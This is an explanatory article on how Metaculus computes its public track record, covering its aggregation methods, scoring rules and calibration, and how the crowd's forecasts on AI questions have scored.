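# Metaculus's Public Track Record: How It Is Computed and What It Shows About AI Forecasts

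## The forecasts that the track record page scores

Metaculus is a forecasting website where thousands of people assign probabilities to future events, from election results to advances in artificial intelligence. The site combines their answers into a single forecast for each question. Its public track record page compares these combined forecasts with what happened and grades them for accuracy and for calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The basic reason to publish a record is that anyone can check several hundred forecasts together, whereas a single 30% forecast can't be checked because it is compatible with either outcome. In *Predictions as Public Works Project*, written for Metaculus, Chevalier counts calibration, accuracy and resistance to manipulation among the conditions for trusting a forecast. On accuracy, he also asks, "accurate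 compared to what other forecast?"

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched Metaculus in 2015, and it is now a public benefit corporation. By late 2023 its users had made over 2 million forecasts, according to *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023), a test of the site's exchange rate forecasts. Metaculus (2025) reported that its contest with the investment firm Bridgewater Associates drew more than 17,000 registrations in early 2025, over ten times the previous year's count.

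Metaculus asks people for their probabilities directly and combines them. Forecasters don't bet money on outcomes, as they would in a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares and the price serves as the probability. Some tournaments pay cash prizes for accuracy, but forecasters who do badly lose only standing.

### From opening to resolution

Staff write many of the questions. Any logged-in user can also propose one, and moderators choose among the proposals and edit them. The record therefore covers questions that these people found interesting and could word precisely, so it is not a random sample of future events.

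The simplest type is the binary question, which asks whether something will happen before a given date and resolves Yes or No. A continuous question asks for a number or a date, and forecasters answer with a probability distribution, using sliders to combine up to five bell-like curves. The question's author sets a range. Forecasters cannot put any probability beyond a closed bound, such as 100% for a vote share, but they can put some beyond an open one. The question "When will a SpaceX Super Heavy Booster fly?" had an upper bound of March 29, 2022, and since no booster had flown by then, it resolved as later than that date. In a 2023 post on its AI forecasts, Metaculus noted that all its older questions had closed bounds, so early forecasters could not express the view that the answer lay outside the range.

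Metaculus also has multiple choice questions, where the probabilities of the options must sum to 100%, and question groups, which put several related questions on one page. It scores each question in a group independently. But the results within a group can be strongly correlated, as in a group on whether something will happen by 2025, by 2026 and by 2027, so a count of resolved questions overstates the amount of independent evidence.

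Every question has three dates. Forecasting begins on the open date and ends on the close date. The resolution date is when the author expects the answer to be known, and it is often a guess. Metaculus strongly discourages changes to the wording after a question opens. For a scheduled event, such as a data release, it advises authors to close the question immediately before the event. For an event at an unknown time, such as a rocket launch, it advises them to specify that the question closes retroactively at a point before the event.

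Metaculus used to advise question authors to close a question between half and two-thirds of the way from its opening to its resolution date, because of the scoring system then in use. This affects comparisons between years, because the last forecast on a question that followed the old advice was made with a third or more of the question's span remaining, while the last forecast on a newer question may have been made just before the event, when much of the uncertainty has gone.

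Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question. They follow the written resolution criteria, not the background text above the criteria, and resolve the question once events have met the criteria or conclusively failed to. The combined forecast can enter the track record only after the question is resolved.

The long-range questions already in the track record lean towards ones where the event happened early. If a question asks whether something will happen before 2040 and it happens in 2027, the question can resolve Yes that year. If it never happens, the question usually won't resolve No until 2040. This bias hardly affects short questions, and it shrinks as deadlines pass, but it is a real concern for topics where many deadlines are decades away.

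### Questions that never count

Metaculus does not score questions that it annuls or resolves as Ambiguous. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when the state of the world is too unclear to settle it, and annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question turns out to be defective. Before April 2023, administrators labelled both kinds Ambiguous.

One question asked whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. Some certainly had, and probably more than 100, but no evidence established the number, so Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous. Another question asked when a fusion reactor would reach ignition but didn't clearly define "ignition", a word researchers use in different ways. Metaculus now gives this question as an example of one to annul.

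Administrators sometimes annul a question that looks answerable, as a third case shows. The question asked whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023. A prominent report of such a loss would have been enough to resolve it Yes, but establishing No would have taken an unreasonable amount of research. If administrators resolved such questions Yes when they could and annulled them otherwise, shrewd forecasters would learn to raise their predictions, because the questions could never resolve No. The policy is therefore to annul a question that has no clear way to resolve No, even if the event occurs.

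This is reasonable and protects the forecasters, but it also means that the record omits a class of questions that were, almost by definition, hard to specify. Conditional questions come in pairs ("if it rains today, will it rain tomorrow?" and "if it does not rain today, will it rain tomorrow?"), and the one whose condition fails is also annulled, automatically. Administrators can re-resolve a question when they find that they got the answer wrong, so even old entries in the record can change.

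### How the Community Prediction works

The Community Prediction is Metaculus's main combined forecast. It is meant to respond when many forecasters change their minds but barely move when one forecaster enters an outlier.

The calculation uses only each person's most recent forecast, however many times they have updated it. It numbers these forecasts from 1 for the oldest to N for the newest, where N is the number of forecasters. It then gives the n-th forecast a weight proportional to e^√n, where e is about 2.718.

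With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast has a weight of e^10. The 81st, counting from the oldest, has a weight of e^9, so the newest counts about 2.7 times as much. The 50th has a weight of roughly e^7.07, so the newest counts about 19 times as much. The newest 10 forecasts make up about 43% of the total weight, and the oldest 50 make up less than 4%. As a rule of thumb, with N forecasters, it takes about √N people forecasting or updating to shift the result substantially, which is 10 people out of 100 but only about 32 out of 1,000.

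For a binary question, the last step is a weighted median. Metaculus sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest probability and adds up their weights in that order. The Community Prediction is the forecast at which the running total reaches half of the total weight. Because only the order of the forecasts matters, a person at the bottom can change a 10% to a 1% without affecting the result.

For a continuous question each forecaster has supplied a distribution, and Metaculus mixes them using the same weights. If F_n(x) is the probability that the n-th forecaster gives to the answer being x or lower, the combined probability is the weighted average:

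F(x) = Σ w(n) F_n(x) / Σ w(n)

A mixture preserves disagreement between forecasters. If two equally weighted forecasters are confident of 2028 and 2040 respectively, the mixture has a peak at each date and very little probability in between. Averaging their dates would instead give 2034, a year neither of them believes in. The drawback of a mixture is that a divided crowd produces a wide distribution even when each member is sure.

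Metaculus illustrates how people joining and leaving affect the result with a five-day binary question and three forecasters:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Bailey | 60% | 60% | 60% | withdrawn | withdrawn |
| Cedar | none yet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Community Prediction | 70% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

When Cedar joins, the Community Prediction falls from 70% to 60%, because Bailey's forecast of 60% is now the middle one. When Bailey withdraws at the end of the third day, it falls to 50%, halfway between the two remaining forecasts. Nobody revised a forecast in either case. Bailey's withdrawal doesn't change earlier values, so the Community Prediction to score for the second day is still 60%.

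The example evidently leaves out the recency weights. With two forecasters, the formula gives the newer forecast about 1.5 times the weight of the older one, so a strict weighted median would equal the newer forecast, not the midpoint between the two. Leaving out the weights can matter a good deal on a question with two or three forecasters, but it hardly matters with a larger crowd, because forecasts near the median tend to be close together.

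The Community Prediction has a different name in downloaded forecast data. When Metaculus reorganised its data interface in 2024, christian told developers in *Updates to Metaculus API* to look for it as "recency_weighted".

### Stale forecasts, early forecasts and bots

*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, points out that "recency" here depends on a forecast's place in the order, such as last or second-to-last, and not on when it was made. On a busy question, a forecast can lose much of its weight within hours, while on a neglected one, a forecast from two years ago may still be the newest and carry the most weight.

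Automatic withdrawal deals with part of this problem. By default, a forecast drops out of the Community Prediction after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it, so on a two-year question it lasts about ten weeks. Metaculus sends a reminder first, and users can change the percentage. Metaculus introduced the option to withdraw between mid-2024 and early 2025. On questions that finished earlier, forecasters who lost interest stayed in the pool until the close, so part of the track record is based on predictions that included a fair number of people who had stopped paying attention.

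Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts do not anchor later forecasters. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a "spot" score, which grades only the forecast standing at one time, normally uses the time when the Community Prediction is revealed. After that, forecasters can see the Community Prediction, unless they choose to hide it, and can move towards it, so a question with 300 forecasters does not necessarily contain 300 independent judgements.

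Bots also forecast on Metaculus, but by default the site leaves them out of the Community Prediction and every other combined forecast. The default Community Prediction therefore comes from human accounts, though the calculation cannot exclude forecasts that people made after consulting an AI model. Metaculus marks exceptions to the default with an "Include Bots" label in the sidebar. For its contests between bots and people, it combines each team's forecasts separately and without the recency weights.

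### The Metaculus Prediction

For seven years Metaculus also ran a second combined forecast, the Metaculus Prediction. It launched in June 2017 and was based on the idea that people who have forecast well in the past should have more influence. The exact algorithm was proprietary, but its main components are known.

One was a reputation score for each forecaster. According to *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, newcomers started at -0.5, and each time a question resolved, their score changed based on how many points they had earned on it relative to other users. The score measured skill reasonably well, but early forecasters typically earned more points than late ones, so a person who joined a question near its end could lose reputation despite forecasting well.

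The other ingredient was extremising, which means pushing the combined probability away from 50%. The usual argument is that each forecaster has only part of the available information and hedges accordingly, which leaves the combined probability too close to 50%. A common method is to raise the odds to a power. With a power of 1.5, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes about 89% (8 to 1), while 50% stays the same. Metaculus did not publish its settings. Extremising improves the forecasts of an underconfident crowd and worsens those of an overconfident one, so the right amount depends on the crowd's level of confidence, which may change.

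In the same analysis, the Metaculus Prediction beat the Community Prediction in most comparisons on 1,033 binary questions with at least 50 forecasters each, though its lead may have been smaller where the crowd was larger. The analysis also tested a cruder method, which kept only the 5 to 30 forecasters with the best reputations. These select groups never clearly beat the full crowd, and on questions with 100 or more forecasters they did worse on average. This may be partly due to outdated forecasts rather than less skill, since a few good forecasters update less often than a crowd does. Still, the results suggest that the Metaculus Prediction gained by giving more weight to the best forecasters while keeping everyone else.

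The Metaculus Prediction may be only slightly more accurate than the Community Prediction. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports an average Brier score of 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the Community Prediction. The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better, but a difference of 0.001 is of little practical use.

*Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* notes that Metaculus usually hid the Metaculus Prediction until a question had closed. Forecasters working on an open question therefore usually saw only the Community Prediction. Metaculus deprecated the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, without giving a reason on its help pages. Past values are still available in the Aggregation Explorer, a tool on the site for comparing ways of combining forecasts. Studies from before the change often report the Metaculus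 Prediction, alone or beside the Community Prediction, so an older accuracy figure for "Metaculus" may refer to either one.

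## How the page computes accuracy and calibration

On any question, the Community Prediction is a series of probabilities, one for each moment when forecasting was open, and the track record page reduces that series to a single score. The score depends on the formula used to compare a forecast with the outcome and on which moments count. Changing either can move the score by more than the gap between the scores of two rival forecasts.

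### Brier, log and Baseline scores

For a binary question, let p be the probability of Yes, and let o be 1 if the question resolves Yes and 0 if it resolves No. The Brier score is then:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecast of 70% gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 on every question, and someone who picks probabilities at random averages about 0.33, as Metaculus noted in 2023.

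The log score uses only P, the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred:

Log score = ln(P)

Here a 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and every other forecast scores below 0, so higher is better, unlike with the Brier score.

The two formulas differ most on confident mistakes. If a forecaster raises a forecast from 99% to 99.9% and is wrong, the Brier score barely worsens, from 0.980 to 0.998, while the log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9. A record with a few very confident misses can therefore have a good Brier score but a poor log score.

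Users found it odd that the log score was always negative. In November 2023, Metaculus introduced two rescaled versions for ranking forecasters, in place of its old points system. The Peer score compares a forecaster with the others on the same question, while the Baseline score compares a forecast with one that treats all outcomes as equally likely. For a binary question the formula is:

Baseline score = 100 × (ln P − ln 0.5) / ln 2

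This gives 0 for a forecast of 50% and +100 for certainty in the right answer. A forecast of 70% scores +49 if the question resolves yes and −74 if it resolves no. Metaculus restricts binary forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so actual scores range from −897 to +99.9. As of November 2023, the average forecaster's score on a binary question was +13. For a multiple choice question with N options, 1/N replaces 0.5 and ln N replaces ln 2.

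Continuous questions need a different version, because the probability of any exact value is zero. The log score then uses the forecast's probability density at the outcome, meaning how thickly the forecast piled up probability there. Metaculus measures density relative to the question's range, so a flat forecast over a closed range has a density of 1 everywhere. Suppose the range is ten years and a forecaster spreads 50% evenly over one of them. The density in that year is 0.5 divided by 0.1, or 5, and if the event falls there the log score is ln 5, about 1.61. The Baseline score is:

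Baseline score = 100 × (ln f − ln b) / 2

where f is the density at the outcome and b is the density of the flat forecast. If both bounds are closed, b is 1. It falls to 0.95 with one open bound and 0.9 with two, because the flat forecast keeps 5% for the region beyond each open bound. Metaculus chose the divisor of 2 so that continuous and binary questions would have roughly equal average scores. The forecaster in the example gets +80.

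The question's author can unintentionally affect this score by choosing a wider or narrower range. If the range had been 20 years, the same 50% on the same year would have a density of 10 and a Baseline score of +115. The score is higher only because the flat forecast now spreads its probability over ten more years. Average scores on continuous questions therefore partly reflect how wide the ranges are.

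Metaculus also adds a small amount of uniform probability to every continuous forecast and limits how sharp its peak can be, which prevents extreme scores. When the answer falls outside the question's range, the forecast has no density there, so Metaculus scores the probability the forecaster put beyond that bound, as if the question were binary.

### Why these scores reward honesty

All these scores are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Some plausible formulas lack this property. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that scores a forecast by the probability it placed on the outcome that occurred. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but a forecast of 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

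For the Brier score, a line of algebra shows why exaggeration fails. If a forecaster believes that the probability is q but reports p, the score to expect is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which comes from the event's uncertainty. The other term is a penalty that is zero only when p equals q.

The log score has the same property but penalizes exaggeration more steeply. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening has an expected Baseline score of +28 if they forecast 80%, +21 if they forecast 90%, and −34 if they forecast 99%.

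### The choice of evaluation time

Suppose a question is open for 100 days and then resolves Yes. The Community Prediction is 40% for the first 60 days, 70% for the next 30 and 95% for the last 10.

| | Forecast | Brier score | Log score | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 40% | 0.36 | −0.92 | −32 |
| Next 30 days | 70% | 0.09 | −0.36 | +49 |
| Last 10 days | 95% | 0.0025 | −0.05 | +93 |
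| Average over all times | | 0.243 | −0.66 | +4.5 |

This forecast looks almost perfect at the close. Its average Brier score over the question's life, with each value weighted by the number of days it stood, is barely better than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get.

In March 2023, Metaculus's track record page evaluated forecasts at the time of resolution by default, and it gave the Community Prediction an average Brier score of about 0.092. Changing the setting to "all times", with no change to the forecasts themselves, raised the score to 0.126, over a third higher.

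Both scores are legitimate, but the score at resolution measures how well the crowd had absorbed the news by the end. People usually consult an open question well before then, so the all-times score is a better guide to the accuracy they can expect, and a score at a fixed time before resolution is better still. The default gives the most flattering picture of accuracy for anyone deciding how far to trust a forecast about next year. Even late forecasts can fail badly. As of that spring, the worst Community Prediction at resolution was on whether the cryptocurrency exchange FTX would default.

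When an event settles a question before its scheduled close, Metaculus can move the effective closing time back to a point when the outcome was still uncertain. This keeps forecasts made after the answer was known from distorting scores at resolution.

Early resolution can also distort scores averaged over time. Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who sees a 20% chance of being fired at a review this week and, if that doesn't happen, a 5% chance at the end of the year. Alex's honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% after that. If the average covered only the time before resolution, Alex could expect a Baseline score of +36 for forecasting honestly but +68 for forecasting 99% this week instead. If Alex were fired this week, the question would resolve immediately and only the 99% forecast would count.

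Metaculus therefore averages forecasters' scores over the whole scheduled period, with a score of zero for any time left after an early resolution. Alex then earns +56 with an honest forecast and +48 with an exaggerated one. If the 100-day question above had been scheduled for 200 days, its Baseline score would be halved, to about +2.3.

This remedy doesn't work for the Brier score, where zero means a perfect forecast. The "all times" Brier score on the 2023 page covered only the period when a question was open, so a question that resolved Yes after a week counted as much as one that took a year to resolve No. Nobody can game the Community Prediction's score the way Alex could, but the average still gives extra weight to the days before early events.

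### How the page has changed

The page has changed several times, and older figures come from different versions of it. Metaculus' *Track record improvements* (2018) announced filters for date and category and a histogram of scores, which can show a cluster of bad misses even when the average is good. In November 2019 Metaculus was still asking users what to add, and its own list included a plot for numerical questions and a way to filter by several categories at once.

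By 2023, a visitor could choose the combined forecast, the score, the evaluation time, the resolution dates and the categories to include. For continuous questions, the page offered the log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS compares the forecast's cumulative probability at each point in the range with a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true answer, then adds up the squared gaps, so lower scores are better. A forecast that peaks just beside the true answer gets some credit under the CRPS, while the log score depends only on the forecast's density at the true answer.

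The 2023 page also had a "Metaculus postdiction", which showed what the latest version of the algorithm behind the Metaculus Prediction would have predicted when each question closed. This is useful for testing the algorithm, but it isn't a record of forecasts published at the time.

In 2024 Metaculus rewrote the whole site and made its code open source, so outsiders can inspect how the site scores questions. The help pages define the Baseline score in detail but don't document the track record page's charts and filters. A figure taken from the page in 2023 may not match one taken after the rewrite, even for the same questions. A figure is of little use for comparison without its date, the score used and the evaluation time.

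### Reading a calibration curve

The average score reflects calibration along with other things, while a calibration curve shows calibration alone. To build the curve, an analyst groups binary forecasts by probability, such as those between 25% and 35%, and calculates the share of questions in each group that resolved Yes. The chart shows the forecast probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. If forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means events happened less often than forecast.

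Chance alone will push points off the diagonal. If n independent questions each have probability p, the standard error of the observed share, which is its typical distance from p, is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If 20 questions are forecast at 30%, the standard error of the share that resolve Yes is about 10 percentage points. The expected number of Yes resolutions is 6, but 4 or 8 would be unremarkable and would put the plotted point at 20% or 40%. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 2 points, so a share of 20% would be strong evidence of miscalibration.

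Charts therefore need uncertainty intervals, and readers need to know what percentage the intervals are meant to cover. Metaculus's 2023 analysis of AI questions used 50% intervals. About half of those would miss the diagonal even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, so a miss alone doesn't indicate poor calibration. With 95% intervals, such a forecaster should see a miss in only about one in 20 groups.

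The formula also assumes that questions are independent. If 500 questions came in 100 sets of five, and the questions in each set always resolved the same way, the standard error would be that of 100 questions, about 4.6 points. Metaculus often gives highly correlated questions less weight in its tournaments. Metaculus's *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* lists correlation as one of the problems to solve before comparing track records, including Metaculus's record with those of other platforms.

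In a calibration curve for all times, one question can contribute to many points on the chart, because a forecast that climbs from 20% to 90% passes through several groups on the way. In one sample of 798 resolved binary questions from the site's earlier years, the top group for forecasts made more than two years ahead contained two questions. Their forecasts were in that group only briefly, soon after the questions opened.

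In that sample, the Community Prediction was very well calibrated for forecasts made less than a year before resolution. For earlier forecasts, events happened less often than predicted, so the calibration curve fell below the diagonal.

### Calibration, accuracy and difficulty

A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing. If 50 of 100 questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who says 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Suppose another forecaster says 90% to half of the questions, of which 45 resolve Yes, and 10% to the rest, of which 5 resolve Yes. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.09, because they can tell the likely events from the unlikely ones.

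In the algebra above, the penalty term is zero when a forecast is perfectly calibrated, so the expected Brier score is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 at a forecast of 50%, 0.16 at 20% and 0.09 at 10%.

The mix of questions can change the average Brier score without any change in skill. A perfectly calibrated crowd that faces 80 questions with a true chance of 10% and 20 with a true chance of 50% can expect an average of 0.122. With the proportions reversed, it can expect 0.218. Miscalibration can have a much smaller effect. If events forecast at 30% happen 20% of the time, it adds only (0.3 − 0.2)², or 0.01, to the average score on those forecasts. A difference of several hundredths between two years or two topics may well come from question difficulty, but it's impossible to tell from the average alone.

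Comparing the actual Brier score with the score expected under perfect calibration can show whether the crowd was overconfident or underconfident. For forecasts made less than a year ahead in the sample of 798 questions, perfect calibration would have implied a score of 0.172, given how confident the forecasts were. The actual score was 0.151. Scoring better than expected means that the crowd was underconfident and would have done better still with forecasts further from 50%. Underconfidence is also consistent with the sagging curve at longer range, where most forecasts were below 50%. If events given 20% happen only 10% of the time, the crowd has both overestimated them and stayed too close to 50%.

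### Results for all questions together

The 2023 page could also score forecasts at a fixed time before resolution. These are the average Brier scores for all binary questions:

| Time before resolution | Questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 | 0.087 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 |
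| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | 0.182 |

As expected, the Community Prediction was less accurate the further it was from resolution, up to one year out. But each row covers a different set of questions, since a question that was open for two months can't appear in the six-month row. Questions that stayed open longer also resolved Yes somewhat less often, which makes good scores easier to get. That may be why the crowd seems to do better at three years than at one.

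The five-year row covers only eight questions, too few to support any conclusion. A single forecast of 90% that turns out wrong adds 0.1 to the average. In 2023 the record was good evidence about forecasts made months ahead, fair evidence about those made a year ahead, and almost no evidence about those made five years ahead.

*Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* compared the Community Prediction with a forecaster who knows only how often earlier questions in the same category resolved Yes. This forecaster used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s Yes resolutions in n questions. It scored 0.247 over all times, hardly better than always saying 50%, while the Community Prediction scored 0.127. Pushing each base rate to 0% or 100% as the question went on made the score worse, at 0.291. The crowd clearly had much more information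 than the base rates alone, although the test can't show how it would compare with a well-informed expert.

The average also depends on how the page treats groups of related questions. In March 2023, the page showed an average of 0.126 over all times for the Community Prediction, while a recalculation from downloaded data gave 0.151. The recalculation left out question groups, which probably explains most of the gap. If so, the page's figure depends substantially on these groups, whose questions tend to resolve together.

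The Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to forecasters with strong records. According to Metaculus, its Brier score was 33% lower than the Community Prediction's in the six months to February 2018, though it was then only eight months old. By 2023, its lead across all questions was small, with a score of 0.122 over all times against 0.127 for the Community Prediction. The gap was only 0.001 for questions that resolved in 2021, but Metaculus doesn't state the evaluation time it used.

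The overall gap is small, but it is larger far from resolution. In the table, the Metaculus Prediction leads by 0.005 at resolution and by 0.034 a year before. Both columns in a row cover the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the difference. The gap probably narrows because most forecasters have seen the same news by the end, so giving some of them more weight matters less.

On continuous questions, by contrast, the Metaculus Prediction and the Community Prediction scored about the same on the CRPS. The Community Prediction did better on the log score, mainly because the Metaculus Prediction was overconfident.

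## How forecasts on AI questions have scored

In March 2023, the track record page gave the Community Prediction an average Brier score of 0.126 on all binary questions, but 0.237 on those in the "artificial intelligence" category. Answering 50% on every question would score 0.25. *Exploring Metaculus’ community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) reported both figures and concluded that the crowd's AI forecasts were close to random.

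In a reply Metaculus published on May 30, 2023, staff members Mühlbacher and Scoblic pooled four AI categories and found 64 resolved binary questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people. The Community Prediction's average score on these questions was 0.207. The Metaculus Prediction, a since-retired forecast that gave proven forecasters more weight, averaged 0.182. These scores are averages over the time each question was open.

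### How the choice of categories mattered

Metaculus files AI questions under several categories, and many questions belong to more than one. In April 2023 the page showed these scores:

| Category | Binary questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 46 | 0.234 | 0.175 |
| AI and machine learning | 45 | 0.210 | 0.166 |
| All AI categories together | 64 | 0.210 | 0.160 |

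The Community Prediction must have averaged about 0.15 on the 18 questions outside the "artificial intelligence" category, and including them lowered the score from 0.237 to 0.210. So both sides had their numbers right, and Grilo had already warned that other categories contained AI questions. But Metaculus was wrong to describe the 0.237 as coming from a "small subset" of its AI questions, at least for binary ones, because the category held 46 of the 64.

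The figures for the Metaculus Prediction match less well. The page showed 0.160 in April, but the reply a month later gave 0.182 for the same number of questions, and Metaculus didn't explain the difference. The Metaculus Prediction's lead over the Community Prediction was therefore between 0.025 and 0.05.

### Was the crowd close to chance?

How good a score of 0.21 sounds depends on how it is explained. Grilo later pointed out that a forecaster would get 0.21 by always giving 54% to whatever actually happened, which sounds barely better than a coin flip. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 30% or 70% on every question would also get 0.21, and most people would find those forecasts useful.

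Metaculus defended its score with a simulation. Its staff treated the average Community Prediction on each of the 64 questions as the true probability, drew random outcomes many times, and scored the forecasts against each set of outcomes. In nearly a quarter of the runs, the score was worse than the actual score of 0.207. A perfectly calibrated crowd could easily have done as badly as the real one, so Metaculus argued that the score was not enough to conclude that the crowd was near chance.

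That conclusion doesn't follow, because the simulation tests only calibration. A crowd that said 50% on every question would also pass, since it would score 0.25 both in every run and in reality. The simulation also assumes that the questions resolve independently, which related questions about AI progress probably don't. More than three quarters of the runs beat the crowd's actual score of 0.207, so the crowd did somewhat worse than its forecasts implied, which may be a sign of overconfidence.

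Across all 64 questions, the crowd probably did beat a constant forecast of 50%, which would score 0.25. Its average Brier score was 0.207. As a rough estimate, if every forecast were 30% or 70% and well calibrated, the standard error of that average would be about 0.023, which makes the crowd's score nearly two standard errors better than 0.25. Correlated questions would weaken this evidence. On the 46 questions in Grilo's category, the score of 0.237 is only about half a standard error better than 0.25, so "close to random" was a fair description of that category, though too harsh for the wider set.

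A forecast of 50% on every question is easy to beat. About 36.5% of the binary questions that Grilo analysed in the "artificial intelligence" category resolved Yes. Giving that probability to every question would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the crowd, though nobody could have known the percentage in advance.

In April 2023 Grilo ran a fairer version of this test, using the base-rate forecaster described earlier. That forecaster scored 0.248 on AI questions, almost the same as on all questions. The Community Prediction's error was 15% lower than the base-rate forecaster's on AI questions and 49% lower on all questions, although the two were scored on slightly different sets of questions.

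Metaculus suspected that AI questions are inherently harder than most. They may be, but the base-rate forecaster did equally well on both sets, so the difficulty can't simply be due to a more even split between Yes and No. If the AI questions were harder, it was probably because the available evidence was less useful for predicting the answers.

Grilo also used 33 binary questions to look for features associated with inaccurate AI forecasts. The Community Prediction was less accurate on questions where it moved a lot without becoming more certain, and perhaps on questions with more forecasts in total. But only one of the 17 features tested had a p-value below 0.05, which is about what chance alone would produce.

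### AI scores by time before resolution

The same analysis gives scores for the "artificial intelligence" category at fixed times before resolution:

| Time before resolution | Questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |

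The Community Prediction did no better a year ahead than always predicting 50%, but with only 13 questions, luck alone could easily move the average by 0.05 in either direction. The three-year row covers a single question, on which the Community Prediction gave the actual outcome about 46% and the Metaculus Prediction gave it about 92%.

The Metaculus Prediction seems to score better further from the event, which is implausible as a general rule and probably reflects which questions stayed open long enough to count. Its lead over the Community Prediction is harder to dismiss, since both columns in a row cover the same questions. Metaculus has retired the Metaculus Prediction, so the forecast with the better record on binary AI questions is no longer available to people using the site today.

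### Continuous questions and the CRPS

Metaculus's reply also covered 88 continuous questions, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 people. It scored them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to a whole distribution. Rescale the question's range to run from 0 to 1. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecast gives to an answer of x or lower, and let H(x) be 0 below the true answer and 1 from there up. Then, as Metaculus defines it:

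CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx, for x from 0 to 1

At each x, the squared term is the Brier score for the binary question "Will the answer be x or lower?", so the CRPS is the average of the Brier scores over every possible threshold. If a forecaster puts all their probability on a single value, the CRPS is the distance between that value and the answer, as a share of the range.

On continuous questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.096 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.103, where lower is better and a flat distribution would have scored 0.172. Metaculus concluded that its forecasters did better on continuous questions than on binary ones. Comparing the Community Prediction's 0.096 with its 0.207 on binary questions exaggerates the difference, because an uninformed forecast would also score lower on continuous questions (0.172 instead of 0.25). Relative to those baselines, the Community Prediction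 cut the error by 44% on continuous questions and 17% on binary ones.

Even the 44% overstates the crowd's skill, because a flat distribution is easy to beat. Suppose a question about a test score has a range of 0 to 100, and everyone knows the answer will be between 60 and 80. Most of the thresholds are then trivial for a person, but the flat forecast still does badly on them. Metaculus resampled its 88 questions and found less than a 0.1% chance of the crowd scoring as badly as the flat forecast. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the crowd's advantage, but much of it could come from knowing roughly where the answer must lie.

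The CRPS can rank two forecasts differently from the log score. Suppose the true test score is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. One forecast spreads 90% of its probability evenly between 52 and 56 and the remaining 10% evenly over the whole scale, while a flat forecast spreads all of its probability evenly over the scale. The first forecast has a much better CRPS (about 0.03 against 0.08, where lower is better) because it was nearly right, but a much worse log score (−2.3 against 0, where higher is better) because it put very little density on 50 itself. The CRPS can't get worse than 1 here, while the log score has no lower limit, so a few overconfident misses can dominate an average log score.

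On AI questions, though, both scores favoured the Community Prediction. Its log score was 0.969, compared with 0.842 for the Metaculus Prediction (higher is better). Metaculus said that the Community Prediction was already overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst, and that extremising made the Metaculus Prediction even more overconfident on them.

### Did forecasters expect too much progress or too little?

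An average score doesn't show the direction of the errors, which may matter more for AI than their size. In its reply, Metaculus cited an earlier study of error direction by the forecaster Charles Dillon. In July 2021 Dillon examined 64 resolved AI questions (a different 64 from the reply's), using the Community Prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life.

Forty-one of the questions were binary, asking whether some development would happen by a given date. The median forecasts implied that 17.5 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the questions were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer was about 2.5%. But a general slowdown in AI would hold back many developments together, so the real chance was higher. When Dillon used the lower-quartile forecast for each question instead of the median, the chance rose to 25%. The Brier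 score was 0.203, almost exactly what perfect calibration would have implied.

The other questions showed no clear bias. Of 16 numerical questions, eight resolved in the direction of faster or less safe progress than predicted, and eight in the opposite direction. Only two answers fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have, so the crowd was overconfident in both directions. Six of the seven resolved date questions had resolved early, but questions about distant dates can only resolve quickly if the event comes early, so Dillon also checked the unresolved questions. The crowd had given five events at least a 75% chance of happening by the time of the analysis, and only two had. Dillon concluded there was weak evidence that forecasters expected more progress than occurred.

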